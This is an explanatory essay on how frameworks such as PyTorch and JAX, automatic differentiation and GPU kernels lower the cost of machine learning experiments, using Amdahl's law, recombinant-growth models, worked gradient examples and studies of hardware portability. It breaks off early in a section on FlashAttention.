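# How research software and tooling widen the range of feasible machine learning experiments

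## What makes a machine learning experiment feasible

In machine learning, programs learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Theory gives only loose guidance about which designs will work, so researchers proceed mostly by trial, building a variant, training it and checking its score. Software and tooling largely determine how much work and computing each trial takes. The main kinds are frameworks such as PyTorch and JAX, which are libraries for writing and running models; low-level code for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most training runs; checkpoints, which are the saved weights of trained or partly trained models; and programs that launch, record and compare runs. More recently, researchers have added coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct code over many steps.

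A typical experiment changes one part of a model, its data or its training, such as the architecture (the arrangement of the model's layers), the loss (a formula that scores how wrong the model's outputs are) or the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the weights to reduce the loss). The researcher trains one model with the change and one without it, under otherwise the same conditions, and compares the two on examples kept out of the training data.

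### The cost of one experiment

To test one idea, a team spends time and computing resources on coding, running and interpreting an experiment. The team writes and debugs the change, then waits days for the experiment to run. Interpreting the results means finding out whether a difference in the scores is real and then what caused it. A bug, a lucky random seed or a badly tuned baseline can each produce a misleading difference.

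The split between coding time and running time varies widely. A small change to a small model may take an afternoon to write and minutes to run, while a change that matters only at large scale can occupy a cluster for weeks. Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, based on eight interviews, describes the work as a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result, in which researchers form hypotheses quickly but take longer to implement them. According to the report, participants agreed that automation over the following five years would apply to coding and debugging, not to forming hypotheses or analysing results. Eight self-reports are weak evidence for any exact split, but they suggest that coding takes a large share of the effort.

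The ability to run experiments seems to matter more when code takes little effort to write. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five researchers at leading AI companies to imagine replacing each employee with 30 digital copies that each think 30 times faster than a human. The interviewers concluded that computing power for experiments would probably still hold progress back, even with this 900-fold increase in mental labour. Interpreting results also takes time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), one bottleneck in AI research is the long time it takes to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved the model.

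An experiment belongs to a team's feasible set if its expected value to that team exceeds its cost, and if the team has the skill and equipment to run it. With value and cost in the same units, say days of work, the first condition is

value > coding + running + interpreting.

The set of feasible experiments therefore differs between a student with one GPU and a company with thousands, even when both have the same ideas. A tool can enlarge the set by lowering any term on the right or by removing the need for a skill the team lacks. Lowering a term does not make an experiment feasible if the sum still exceeds the experiment's value.

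Tools can change the rate, reach, and yield of a researcher's experiments. Rate is the number of experiments completed in a given time. Reach is how far the experiments extend beyond what the researcher would have tried without the tool. Yield is the share of experiments that produce a useful and correct finding. A tool that improves one of these may not improve the others. For example, a researcher who can launch a variant in a minute may launch many without much thought, which raises the rate but lowers the yield.

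### Recombination and its limit

Most experiments combine known parts in a way that nobody has yet tried. *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) builds a theory of economic growth on the same observation. It models new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as an agricultural station cross-pollinates existing plant varieties to breed better ones. Each successful combination adds to the stock of ideas and can be used in later combinations.

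The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* illustrates the model with a numerical example. A stock of 100 ideas contains 4,950 distinct pairs. If 1 per cent of pairs yield a useful idea, testing them all adds 49 ideas. The stock of 149 then contains 11,026 pairs, of which 6,076 are new, and these add 61 more. Growth is modest for several rounds and then accelerates sharply, with about 1.6 million untested pairs in period 5 and 153 million in period 6. If each test costs $1 million, the whole output of the United States in 2020, some $21 trillion, would pay for 21 million tests a year, which is enough for period 5 but not for period 6. From then on, growth depends on the resources available for testing, because nobody can afford to test the additional combinations. Weitzman concludes that growth is ultimately limited by the capacity to process potential ideas into usable form, not by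 the supply of them.

Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) found the same long, slow period and sudden take-off in a model where people only combine and modify the goods they already have. Later work, such as *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026), adds AI to the search.

This argument depends heavily on the assumption that a fixed share of combinations is viable. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) cites the economist George Akerlof, who wondered whether most combinations were like "chicken ice cream". Jones instead gives every combination a random quality and assumes that only the best one is used. After K independent draws, the chance that the next draw beats the best so far is about 1/K, whatever the distribution, so improvement gets steadily harder. If qualities follow an exponential distribution, the best result rises only with the logarithm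 of the number of draws, so exponential growth in draws produces only linear progress. Jones recovers exponential growth by letting the number of combinations rise as 2 to the power N, where N is the number of ingredients that researchers have evaluated and grows exponentially.

*Taking a stab at some psychohistory* points out that this result requires Jones's researchers to be able to sort through the possibilities at no cost and spend money only on the promising ones. If every combination cost something to examine, progress would slow. Machine learning seems closer to this second case. Researchers do discard many combinations by judgment or after a small trial run, but often they can only learn whether two parts work together by training the model. They then have to pay for an experiment to evaluate the combination, so the cost of experiments is the limiting factor.

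A related idea comes from biology. In *The Adjacent Possible*, Kauffman (2003) suggested that living systems keep expanding into the "adjacent possible", the things within one step of what already exists, and that this increases the diversity of what can happen next. Athabasca University's *The Adjacent Possible*, a short commentary on his talk, applies the same idea to technologies, where each development opens up possibilities for the next.

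### Two hundred combinations and 220 days

Suppose a team has ten architectures, five optimisers and four losses. It can train a model with any combination of the three, which gives 10 × 5 × 4 = 200 possible models. The team has 220 working days, does one thing at a time and, for now, needs no time to interpret results.

| Coding per experiment | Running per experiment | Days per experiment | Experiments in 220 days | Gain |
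|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 1 day | 11 | 20 | – |
| 1 day | 1 day | 2 | 110 | 5.5-fold |
| 0.1 day | 1 day | 1.1 | 200 | 10-fold |
| 10 days | 0.1 day | 10.1 | 21 | 1.1-fold |

Cutting coding time tenfold lets the team run 5.5 times as many experiments, because running each one still takes a day, which is now half of the total time instead of an eleventh. Another tenfold cut in coding time would less than double the number. Buying faster hardware first would barely increase it, as the last row shows.

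Computer scientists know this pattern as Amdahl's law. In *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* (1967), Amdahl argued against relying on many processors running in parallel. About 40 per cent of the instructions in production runs were for data housekeeping, which a machine had to do sequentially. He thought designers might halve that share but were unlikely to cut it to a third of its size, and the remaining housekeeping would limit the machine to five to seven times the sequential speed. He concluded that effort spent speeding up the parallel part was wasted unless the sequential part sped up by nearly as much.

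The usual formula, as *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) gives it in a discussion of AI tools for hardware design, is

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s),

where f is the share of total time that the accelerated stage takes up, s is the speed-up of that stage and S is the speed-up of the whole. For the team above f is 10/11 and s is 10, so S is 5.5. If coding took no time at all, S would reach 1/(1 − f), or 11, and could go no higher. The share matters far more than the speed-up: in the case that *Between Spark and Silicon* works out, where the accelerated stage takes 20 per cent of the time, making it 20 times faster speeds up the whole by a factor of only 1.235.

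The formula assumes that one stage waits for the other, but in real workflows they often overlap. If the team writes the next experiment while the machine trains the last one, the slower stage limits the number of experiments. Cutting coding from ten days per experiment to one then raises that number from about 22 to all 200. But the people who write the code also have to interpret the results. If every result needs a day of study, each experiment takes 11 days of their time before the cut and 2 days after it, even with training in the background, so the gain is again 5.5-fold.

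*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models the human effort that remains in AI-assisted work. It treats a task as many small decisions, some fraction of which are novel, meaning that the AI system cannot predict what the person wants. The person has to specify those decisions, check the output and correct errors. Each of these efforts grows in proportion to the size of the task, so a better system lowers the human effort per decision, but the total still grows in the same way. Liang concedes that this proportionality is built into the assumptions, and that automatic tests or a system that learns during the task could break it. The model still implies that AI tools save the least effort on unfamiliar work, so they may help more with experiments that resemble earlier ones.

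The extra 90 experiments raise the team's chance of trying the single best of the 200 combinations from 10 to 55 per cent, if it picks combinations at random. By the 1/K rule, however, the team would expect to set a new personal best (counting the first result) about 3.6 times in 20 experiments and only about 5.3 times in 110. A lower success rate can also offset the gain. Twenty careful experiments produce five findings if a quarter of them succeed, while 110 hasty ones produce five or six if a twentieth succeed.

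### Why a shared interface matters

The example assumes that any architecture will work with any optimiser and any loss, which is possible only because the software was designed that way. When researchers write parts separately, each part has its own conventions, and joining two of them requires an adapter, code that converts one part's output into the input the other needs. N parts need up to N(N − 1)/2 adapters, one for each pair. If everyone agrees on a common interface, N adapters are enough, one for each part.

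Nineteen parts need at most 171 adapters. The team would need fewer, because parts of the same kind, such as two optimisers, never have to fit each other. Counting only pairs of different kinds gives 50 + 40 + 20 = 110 adapters, compared with 19 with an interface. The gap widens as the collection grows. An eleventh architecture opens 20 further combinations either way, but it needs nine more adapters without an interface and one with it.

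The interface between an architecture and an optimiser can be narrow. Many optimisers need only a list of the model's weights and each weight's gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. Such an optimiser works with any architecture for which a framework can supply both, so different people can develop the two parts independently.

Most of the benefit of a common interface goes to people who reuse parts that others have written. If each of the nineteen parts takes ten days to write to the common standard, a team that writes them all spends 190 of its 220 days on coding. The remaining 30 days allow only slightly more than the 20 experiments it began with. A second team that downloads the finished parts can run all 200 combinations with time to spare.

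Shared tooling also has drawbacks. *How do top AI labs vet architecture algorithm changes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a researcher who says that a code base able to support many people's research at once is often complex, and that someone working alone iterates much faster. Testing an idea that does not fit the interface also still takes the full ten days.

### What would count as widening

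A tool widens the range of feasible experiments when it lets people run experiments they would otherwise never have run. A team that completes 110 experiments instead of 20 is working faster, but may not be running any experiments of that kind. Suppose a tool reduces the work an experiment requires from 11 days to 2. If the team was willing to spend 30 days on it, the experiment was already feasible, and the tool may only produce the result sooner. An experiment on which the team would spend at most five days becomes feasible with the tool, and nobody on the team would ever have run it otherwise. Evidence that tools widen the range has to come from experiments of this second kind, or from experiments by people who previously lacked the skill or equipment to run them.

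It is hard to show that a tool made new kinds of experiments feasible, because nobody can observe the same team in the same year without the tool. Counts of papers or training runs cannot settle the question, since they rise whether researchers are running new kinds of experiments or just more of the familiar ones. Better evidence would come from comparing similar groups when only one of them has the tool, or from checking whether the work combines components that no earlier paper combined and whether newcomers to a method are doing it.

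Economists have tried measures of this kind on other research tools. In *Deep Learning in Science*, Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier (2020) measured novelty across fields by new combinations of scientific journals, and measured citations separately. In the health sciences, papers that used deep learning (machine learning with many-layered networks) scored lower on novelty but received more citations on average, with more variation between papers. Bianchini and colleagues also describe a study by Furman and Teodoridis of Microsoft's Kinect, a gaming sensor that automated three-dimensional motion tracking. That study examined the amount, diversity and direction of research separately, and found that the amount and diversity increased and the direction shifted.

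Faster research can also come with a narrower range of topics. Bazzichi and colleagues cite work by Hao and others, on papers from 1980 to 2025, in which natural scientists who adopted AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, while the volume of topics under study shrank by 4.63 per cent. The threefold difference probably overstates the tools' effect, since early adopters may well have been more productive already. The narrowing is harder to attribute to individual habits, because a field can narrow even when each scientist tries more varied things than before, if they all move towards the same topics.

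## Automatic differentiation and the frameworks built on it

Training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps, and each step requires the gradient of the loss, which lists the loss's rate of change with respect to each weight. Gradient descent, the basic method, subtracts a small multiple of each rate from the corresponding weight and then computes a new gradient. Large models have billions of weights and train for thousands of steps, so researchers can train them only if they can compute gradients accurately and efficiently.

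### Deriving gradients by hand

Researchers used to derive gradients by hand and then code them. Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015), in the survey *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning*, describe this work as slow and prone to error. Every model needed separate code for the loss and its gradient, and a change to the first required a matching change to the second.

The function f(x1, x2) = x1·x2 + sin(x1) has the gradient (x2 + cos(x1), x1). If a researcher replaces sin(x1) with sin(x1·x2), both entries change, to (x2 + x2·cos(x1·x2), x1 + x1·cos(x1·x2)). A researcher deriving the gradient by hand might correct one entry and forget the other. The program may still run and the model may still learn, only less well, so the researcher may wrongly blame the idea being tested. A real network has far more terms, and so more chances for such mistakes. Hand derivation therefore made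 experiments slower to code and harder to interpret, and it excluded people who didn't know the necessary calculus.

Algebra programs such as Mathematica can differentiate a model, but the resulting formulas can be exponentially longer than the original. They also require the model to be written as a closed-form formula, which limits the use of loops and branches.

### Reverse mode, step by step

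Automatic differentiation computes exact derivatives of a program by applying the chain rule to its elementary operations, such as additions, multiplications and sines. When a result depends on an input through intermediate values, the chain rule multiplies the rates of change along each path from the input to the result, then adds the products.

Training uses a version called reverse mode, which has two stages. The program first runs forward as usual while the software records every operation and its result. The software then goes through the record from last to first and works out the output's sensitivity to each recorded value, meaning how fast the output changes as that value changes. For the function above, at x1 = 2 and x2 = 3, the record contains three operations:

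| Operation | Result | Sensitivity of f to the result | Contribution passed back |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = x1·x2 | 6 | 1 | 3 to x1, 2 to x2 |
| b = sin(x1) | 0.909 | 1 | −0.416 to x1 |
| f = a + b | 6.909 | 1 | 1 to a, 1 to b |

The backward pass starts in the bottom row. The sensitivity of f to itself is 1, and because f is a sum, its sensitivity to a and to b is also 1. The sine contributes cos(2), or −0.416, to the total for x1. The multiplication contributes 3 to the total for x1, because a small rise in x1 raises the product by three times as much, and 2 to the total for x2. The two contributions for x1 add up to 2.584, so the gradient is (2.584, 2), which matches the formula derived by hand.

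The researcher never needs that formula. A framework's developers write one backward rule for each elementary operation, and the software combines the rules. If the researcher replaces sin(x1) with sin(x1·x2), the software records different operations and works backward through those instead.

### The cost of a gradient

Reverse mode is also fast. For any function with a single output,

cost of the gradient ≤ ω × cost of the function,

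where ω is a small constant that does not depend on the number of inputs. Mathematicians call this the cheap gradient principle. It holds because each forward operation adds only a limited amount of backward work. One multiplication, for example, leads to two more in the backward pass, one for each factor, which makes three in total. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, gives a ratio of exactly 3 for polynomial operations when only multiplications count.

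The constant depends on what one counts. *On the complexity of nonsmooth automatic differentiation* (Bolte, Boustany and colleagues, 2022) cites a 1983 proof by Baur and Strassen that it is at most 5 for functions that use only basic arithmetic. Baydin and colleagues give a general bound of 6 and a typical value of 2 to 3, while *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives a usual value of 4 to 5.

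The simplest alternative is finite differences, which means changing one input slightly, running the function again and measuring how much the output moves. Raising x1 from 2 to 2.01 in the example gives an estimate of 2.579 instead of 2.584. A smaller step reduces this error until rounding errors dominate. The larger problem is that n inputs require n + 1 runs, as *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026) explains. If a model has a million weights and its loss takes 10 milliseconds to compute, one gradient takes almost three hours by finite differences, but about 30 milliseconds by reverse mode if computing the gradient takes three times as long as computing the loss.

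Baydin and colleagues timed both methods, as well as forward mode, on a formula for the free energy of a mixed fluid. Forward mode is a version of automatic differentiation that computes derivatives alongside the values and needs one pass per input. The table gives the time to compute the gradient as a multiple of the time to compute the formula itself.

| Number of inputs | Finite differences | Forward mode | Reverse mode |
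|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6.9 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| 22 | 17.2 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| 50 | 28.6 | 7.7 | 2.0 |

Finite differences take less time than n + 1 runs would suggest, but their times keep rising with the number of inputs, while the times for reverse mode stay at about 2.

The principle does not extend to functions with many outputs, where the computation can grow in proportion to the number of outputs. Training avoids this problem because the loss is a single number. Many networks also contain operations with kinks, such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and has no derivative at zero. Frameworks assign a derivative there, often 0. Bolte and colleagues proved that the backward pass still takes at most a constant multiple of the forward pass's computation for such programs.

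However, reverse mode needs a lot of memory. In the example, the backward rule for the multiplication uses the values 2 and 3, so the software has to keep them until the backward pass reaches that operation. Memory use therefore grows with the number of operations the program performs, and a model can exceed a GPU's memory during training even if it fits easily when it only makes predictions.

The usual remedy, called checkpointing, is to discard some values and recompute them later. (Saved model weights are also called checkpoints, but they are unrelated.) Suppose a network has 100 layers and the software stores the result of every tenth layer. During the backward pass it recomputes ten layers at a time from the nearest stored result. It holds about 20 results at once instead of 100, but needs one extra forward run. If the backward pass takes twice as long as the forward run, each training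 step takes a third longer. Baydin and colleagues cite an implementation for recurrent networks, which process a sequence one element at a time, that saved up to 95 per cent of the memory but took 33 per cent more computing time. Checkpointing lets a team with a small GPU run some experiments that would otherwise be impossible on it.

### From static graphs to ordinary programs

Reverse mode existed long before most machine learning researchers used it in its general form. According to Griewank, several people discovered it independently from the 1960s onwards, among them Seppo Linnainmaa, who used it in 1970 to study rounding errors. Bernt Speelpenning wrote the first fully automatic implementation in 1980. Backpropagation, the special case for neural networks, became famous in 1986. Yet Baydin and Pearlmutter (2014), in *Automatic Differentiation of Algorithms for Machine Learning*, still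 found that practitioners made "scant use of available tools". Much neural network software supplied ready-made layers with hand-coded backward steps, and anyone who invented a new kind of layer had to code its backward step by hand. The delay suggests that researchers needed convenient software as much as the algorithm.

Theano, which a group at the University of Montreal began developing in 2008, let researchers avoid deriving gradients by hand for any model they could express in its operations. As Al-Rfou, Alain and colleagues (2016) explain in *Theano*, the user's Python program first builds a graph of the variables and operations, without computing anything. Theano then adds the operations for the gradient, simplifies the graph and compiles it into fast code for a CPU or GPU. Researchers could also use the gradient in other expressions, such as a new rule for updating the weights, and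 differentiate it again.

The graph was static, meaning its structure did not change with the data. To repeat an operation, a user could copy it into the graph once per repetition, but only if the number of repetitions was known beforehand. For sentences, which vary in length, Theano needed a special loop operation called Scan. By 2016 its developers acknowledged that Theano might need a better way to express nested loops, recursion and attention mechanisms (in which a model weighs different parts of its input). Debugging was also hard, because an intermediate variable had no value until the compiled program ran.

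These limits affected which experiments people could run. KDnuggets' *Autograd*, an article about another differentiation library, describes a robotics team that connected a neural network to a physics simulator and computed gradients through both. The team was using Theano and could not differentiate through conditional statements, so it had to limit the types of contact it simulated between objects. Theano did have an operation for conditionals, so the obstacle may have been practical.

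Torch, a framework for the Lua language, computed each expression as soon as the program reached it. Users saw results immediately and could write ordinary loops and conditions, but Torch had no complete computation graph to optimise in advance.

Google's TensorFlow kept the static graph but let users change more of the training process. Google's earlier system, DistBelief, stored and updated weights through a C++ program that ran across many machines. In *TensorFlow*, Abadi, Barham and colleagues (2016) explain that users, most of whom were used to languages such as Python, had to modify this program to add an optimiser or try an unconventional architecture. TensorFlow's graph included the weights and the rules for updating them, so users could build a new optimiser from existing operations and run it on one machine or on hundreds. *Dynamic Control Flow in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2018)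 describes how the graph could also contain loops and conditions. Users could differentiate through these and distribute them across machines, but had to write them in TensorFlow's own operations.

PyTorch's developers followed the approach that Chainer and DyNet had pioneered and dropped the separate stage of building a graph. *PyTorch* (Paszke, Lerer and colleagues, 2019) describes how the library records operations while a normal Python program runs, making a new record each time. Suppose a program computes x1·x2 + sin(x1) when x1 is greater than 1 and x1 + x2 otherwise. At (x1, x2) = (2, 3), the record contains only the three operations from the earlier table. The backward pass goes through those operations and needs no information about the condition.

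This made it easy to experiment with networks whose structure depends on the data, such as a model that follows the grammatical tree of each sentence. It also simplified unusual forms of training, such as generative adversarial networks, in which one model produces fake examples while another learns to distinguish them from real ones. The researcher must coordinate two models and two losses, but Paszke and colleagues write the whole training step as a short Python function. Results are also easier to check because researchers can inspect any intermediate value with a print statement or a standard debugger.

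Static graphs had the clear advantage that a compiler could optimise the whole computation in advance. PyTorch's developers were willing to accept a 10 per cent loss of speed for a much simpler tool, but not a doubling of running time. They report that 296 submissions to the 2019 ICLR conference, a major machine learning meeting, mentioned PyTorch. That is evidence of rapid uptake, but not of new kinds of experiments.

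### Derivatives as building blocks

JAX, which Google researchers released in 2018, has an operation called `grad` that takes a function and returns a function that computes its gradient. Its `vmap` operation turns a function for one example into a function for a whole batch, and `jit` compiles a function into fast code. Because each operation returns a function, researchers can combine them. Applying `grad` twice, for instance, gives second derivatives. For the example function, the second derivative with respect to x1 is −sin(x1), which is −0.909 at x1 = 2.

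The combination `vmap(grad(loss))` computes a separate gradient for each example in a batch. A normal backward pass produces only the average gradient, which is all that ordinary training needs. Without `vmap`, a researcher who wanted separate gradients for a batch of 256 examples would have to run 256 backward passes one after another or derive special formulas for each layer. Researchers use separate gradients to limit how much one person's data can affect a model, or to look for mislabelled examples. The method needs more memory because the program may have to hold all 256 gradients at once.

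Researchers can also differentiate through the optimiser. Suppose a model has a single weight w = 1 and its loss is w². The gradient is 2, so a step size of 0.1 moves the weight to 0.8 and lowers the loss to 0.64. The update consists of ordinary arithmetic, so the framework can differentiate the new loss with respect to the step size. The derivative is −3.2, so a slightly larger step would have lowered the loss further. Researchers can therefore use gradient descent to tune the training procedure, or to find starting weights from which a model learns new tasks in a few steps. Theano and PyTorch can also do this, but in JAX it requires little more than another call to `grad`.

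Compilation brings back some of the limits of static graphs. Inside a function that `jit` compiles, a Python `if` cannot depend on the values in the data, so the researcher has to use a special conditional operation. In 2016, Al-Rfou and colleagues had already suggested combining an interpreter's flexibility with a compiler's speed. PyTorch's developers have since added their own versions of `grad`, `vmap` and compilation, so the choice of framework now restricts experiments less than it once did.

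In 2025 and 2026, researchers mainly use PyTorch and JAX, and PyTorch seems to be more common. *Beyond Numerical Hessians*, a paper on modelling the forces between atoms, names both as tools for computing derivatives. *MapsTorch*, which analyses X-ray measurements, and *TumorTwin*, which simulates tumour growth, both rely on PyTorch. These examples show that scientists outside machine learning also use the frameworks, but they don't show what share of machine learning researchers use each one.

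Theano's developers stopped work on it in 2017, according to *Unveiling the frontiers of deep learning* (2023). Software that depended on it had to move to another framework or go without Theano updates. *Convis*, a toolbox for modelling early vision, was rewritten in PyTorch, and its Theano version was discontinued. A framework saves its users work, but they may have to rewrite some of their code if its developers abandon it. This risk is one reason to choose the most widely used framework.

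### Where automatic differentiation fails

Automatic differentiation gives the derivative of the program as written, and sometimes that derivative is useless. If a model picks the highest-scoring word from a list, a tiny change in the scores almost never changes the pick, so the derivative is zero and does not show whether another word would have been better. Conditions in a program create a similar problem. In the earlier example with two formulas, the gradient at (2, 3) describes only the formula the program used and does not show whether the other would have produced a better result.

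Researchers can work around discrete choices by letting the model choose at random and making choices more likely when they lead to good results. This gives a gradient that is correct on average but very noisy. They can also replace the choice with a smooth approximation, but the model then trains on a slightly different problem.

Long loops cause other problems. *TumorTwin* simulates tumor growth over many time steps, and the record of operations often becomes too large for the available memory. The package therefore offers the adjoint method, which solves a related set of equations backwards in time and needs a fixed amount of memory but more computation. Even with enough memory, the gradient may become unusable. If each of 100 steps multiplies a sensitivity by 1.1, the final value is almost 14,000 times the first, while a factor of 0.9 shrinks it almost to zero.

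Frameworks also cannot normally differentiate code written outside them. In Flux's *What Is Differentiable Programming?*, an essay from the makers of a machine learning library for the language Julia, Mike Innes complains that researchers have to rewrite existing physics simulators in a restricted modelling language. He estimates that this can turn a ten-line script into a research project of several years. *More compatible coding for machine learning*, from MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL), gives the example of a researcher who wants to include a disease simulator written in C++ in a model for pandemic planning. A CSAIL team built a tool called Enzyme for such cases. Enzyme differentiates programs after a compiler has translated them into a common intermediate form, so it works with C, C++, Rust, Swift and Julia. The team reports that the resulting programs run up to four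 times faster than those from existing tools, because the compiler can optimise the code before Enzyme differentiates it. Even when a framework can differentiate an unusual operation, it may run that operation too slowly for a large experiment.

### EvoGrad and evolutionary search

Automatic differentiation had hardly affected evolutionary computation. Most evolutionary algorithms create random variants of a solution, test them and keep the best, so they have no gradient to compute. Natural evolution strategies are an exception. In *Introducing EvoGrad*, Stanley, Lehman and Clune (2019) describe a library they built for these strategies with colleagues at Uber.

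These algorithms treat a population as a probability distribution instead of a list of individuals. The distribution might be a bell curve around a centre μ, from which the program draws individuals x and measures their fitness F(x). The fitness function may have jumps and no usable derivative, but the average fitness changes smoothly as μ moves. Its gradient is

the average of F(x) · (x − μ)/σ²,

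where σ² is the variance of the bell curve. Individuals with high fitness pull the centre towards themselves. This is the same random-choice method that researchers use for discrete choices, and it is noisy for the same reason.

In one example, Stanley and colleagues start with a population centred at 1 and define fitness as −(x − 5)², which is highest at x = 5. The true gradient at the start is 8, so the centre should increase. The program estimates the gradient from 100 individuals, shifts the centre and repeats until the population gathers around 5.

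The formula above holds only for a bell curve of fixed width and for average fitness. For another distribution or goal, researchers had to derive a new formula by hand, just as neural network researchers once did for each new architecture. EvoGrad, which runs on PyTorch, supplies an average that the software can differentiate automatically, so researchers can change the goal by editing a few lines of code.

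The team built the library while developing evolvability ES, an algorithm that looks for populations whose members behave as differently as possible. In a test with a simulated four-legged robot, it found a single set of network weights that, with small random changes, produced robots that walked in all directions. A standard evolution strategy would typically find one good way of walking. One version of evolvability ES measures diversity by the variance of behaviour, and Stanley and colleagues say its gradient would be fairly easy to derive by hand. Another uses entropy, which is highest when the population covers all behaviours evenly, and they present its gradient as much harder to derive.

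EvoGrad made it practical to try goals that researchers might otherwise have avoided because of the mathematics. This is some evidence that such tools widen the range of experiments researchers can try, as well as letting them run experiments faster. An undergraduate intern, Alex Gajewski, led the work, which fits the idea that these tools let less experienced people try new methods. But the account comes from the library's own developers, some of them leading experts in the field, who might well have derived the formulas by hand if they had needed to.

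## GPU libraries, compilers and the cost of unusual operations

A framework can differentiate almost any operation a researcher writes, but a GPU may run an unusual operation many times more slowly than a standard one. The speed depends on the kernel, a small program that carries out an operation on the GPU. When a PyTorch program multiplies two matrices, the framework launches a kernel that specialists have tuned for that GPU. If nobody has tuned a kernel for an operation, the researcher has to combine several existing kernels or write a new one.

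### Why moving data often costs more than arithmetic

A GPU has a large main memory and a much smaller, faster memory next to its arithmetic units. A kernel loads numbers from main memory, calculates with them and writes the results back. In *Benchmarking Attention for Tabular Foundation Models*, Schambach, Biehl and Thelin (2026) estimate that NVIDIA's H100 chip can perform about 500 arithmetic operations in the time it takes to move one byte. For each number, the ReLU operation reads two bytes, makes one comparison and writes two bytes, so the arithmetic takes about a two-thousandth as long as moving the data. Multiplying two matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers uses each number thousands of times and needs almost 1,400 arithmetic operations per byte, which is enough to keep the arithmetic units busy.

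Fusion reduces memory traffic by combining several operations in one kernel. Suppose a layer scales an array, adds a constant and applies ReLU. Three separate kernels would each read and write the whole array. A fused kernel reads each number once, performs all three operations and writes the result once. It does the same arithmetic with a third of the memory traffic, so it should run about three times faster.

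Fast kernels are hard to write. A programmer has to divide the work among thousands of threads, decide which numbers to keep in fast memory, and load the next ones before the arithmetic units run out of work. The best choices differ between chips. NVIDIA's cuDNN library, which dates from 2014, supplies tuned kernels for standard neural network layers, and frameworks call them automatically. Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025) note in *KernelBench* that such libraries require substantial effort from experts. A student can use these kernels by writing one line of PyTorch, without knowing how they work.

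### Operations outside the library

Suppose a standard layer accounts for half of a two-day training run, and a researcher replaces it with a new layer that runs eight times slower. The run now takes nine days, one for the rest of the model and eight for the new layer. If the researcher has only two days, the new model gets less than a quarter of the training that the old one got. The comparison then partly measures the quality of the kernels, so the new layer may do badly even if the idea behind it is good.

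In *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut*, Barham and Isard (2019) argue that this problem was holding back research. They ran into it while working on capsule networks, whose units pass on small groups of numbers instead of single ones. According to a blog summary with the same title, they measured the networks' main operation, a convolution over capsules, and found that it ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but not on GPUs or on TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning.

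Tools such as Tensor Comprehensions and PlaidML could generate new kernels, but only from small pieces of code. In a test on an ordinary two-dimensional convolution, an hour of automatic search still produced a kernel that was eight times too slow. In another case, Tensor Comprehensions took about 17 minutes to find a kernel that beat hand-tuned code. That is short compared with a training run of several days, but a model can need many kernels. Twenty such searches would take almost six hours, and a researcher who changed the operations might have to repeat them.

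For capsules, the best solution was to rewrite the operation using operations that TensorFlow and PyTorch already supported. This version copied and rearranged about a hundred times more data than necessary. This shows that capsule networks took a lot of computing resources to test, but it doesn't show that they would have outperformed standard networks with better kernels.

Barham and Isard also argue that rigid kernels lead to rigid programming languages. An array of images has dimensions for the image number, height, width and colour, and most code refers to them by position. Named dimensions without a fixed order would make programs easier to read and reuse. However, existing kernels expect a fixed order, so a language with named dimensions is hard to connect to them. Kernel developers have little reason to support flexible orders because no popular language uses them. According to the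 blog summary, programmers can already give a position a readable name in their own code, although this does not remove the fixed order.

The fixed data layout also makes whole programs harder to speed up. A compiler might find a better layout for a complete model, but the tuned kernels accept only a few. According to the summary, compilers such as XLA and TVM therefore used a fixed layout for each compute-heavy operation and inserted conversions where two layouts did not match.

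### Moving code between types of chip

Even standard operations can become slow or fail when researchers move them to a different type of chip. *The Grand Illusion* (Mince, Dinh and colleagues, 2023) measured how often this happens. Sara Hooker, a co-author, had earlier coined the term "hardware lottery" for the way available hardware favours some ideas over others.

They listed every function in TensorFlow, PyTorch and JAX and ranked each framework's functions by how often they appear in public Python code. They took the 20 most common functions from each framework, plus five random ones from each tenth of its ranking. Removing duplicates and functions they could not test left 63 to 65 per framework. They adapted the frameworks' own tests for these functions and ran them on an NVIDIA T4 GPU and a TPU. The table shows the share of functions that failed at least one test.

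| Framework | Failed on GPU | Failed on TPU |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% |
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% |

Popular PyTorch functions were no less likely to fail than others, and 46 per cent of the 20 most common failed on the TPU. A newer GPU made little difference, as failure rates on the A100 were almost the same as on the T4.

Functions that worked could still be too slow to use. On the TPU, 81.4 per cent of the PyTorch functions took more than ten times as long as on the GPU. PyTorch's sorting function `argsort` took 0.16 milliseconds on the GPU and 948 milliseconds on the TPU. But in JAX, which Google designed with TPUs in mind, 91.8 per cent of the functions ran faster on the TPU.

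These slowdowns may overstate the effect on a real experiment. Many of the tests took a fraction of a millisecond on the GPU, so fixed delays could account for much of the difference. Those delays matter less in long computations. The tests also used PyTorch 1.12, which is several years old, so current failure rates are probably different. Still, in 2023 a researcher with working PyTorch code and access to TPUs could not assume that the code would run on them.

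### How FlashAttention made attention fast

Attention is the central operation in transformers, the networks behind large language models. Each position in a sequence produces three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The model scores every pair of positions by multiplying the query of one with the key of the other. A function called softmax turns each query's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values:

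output = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V,

where Q, K and V contain all the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of each query.

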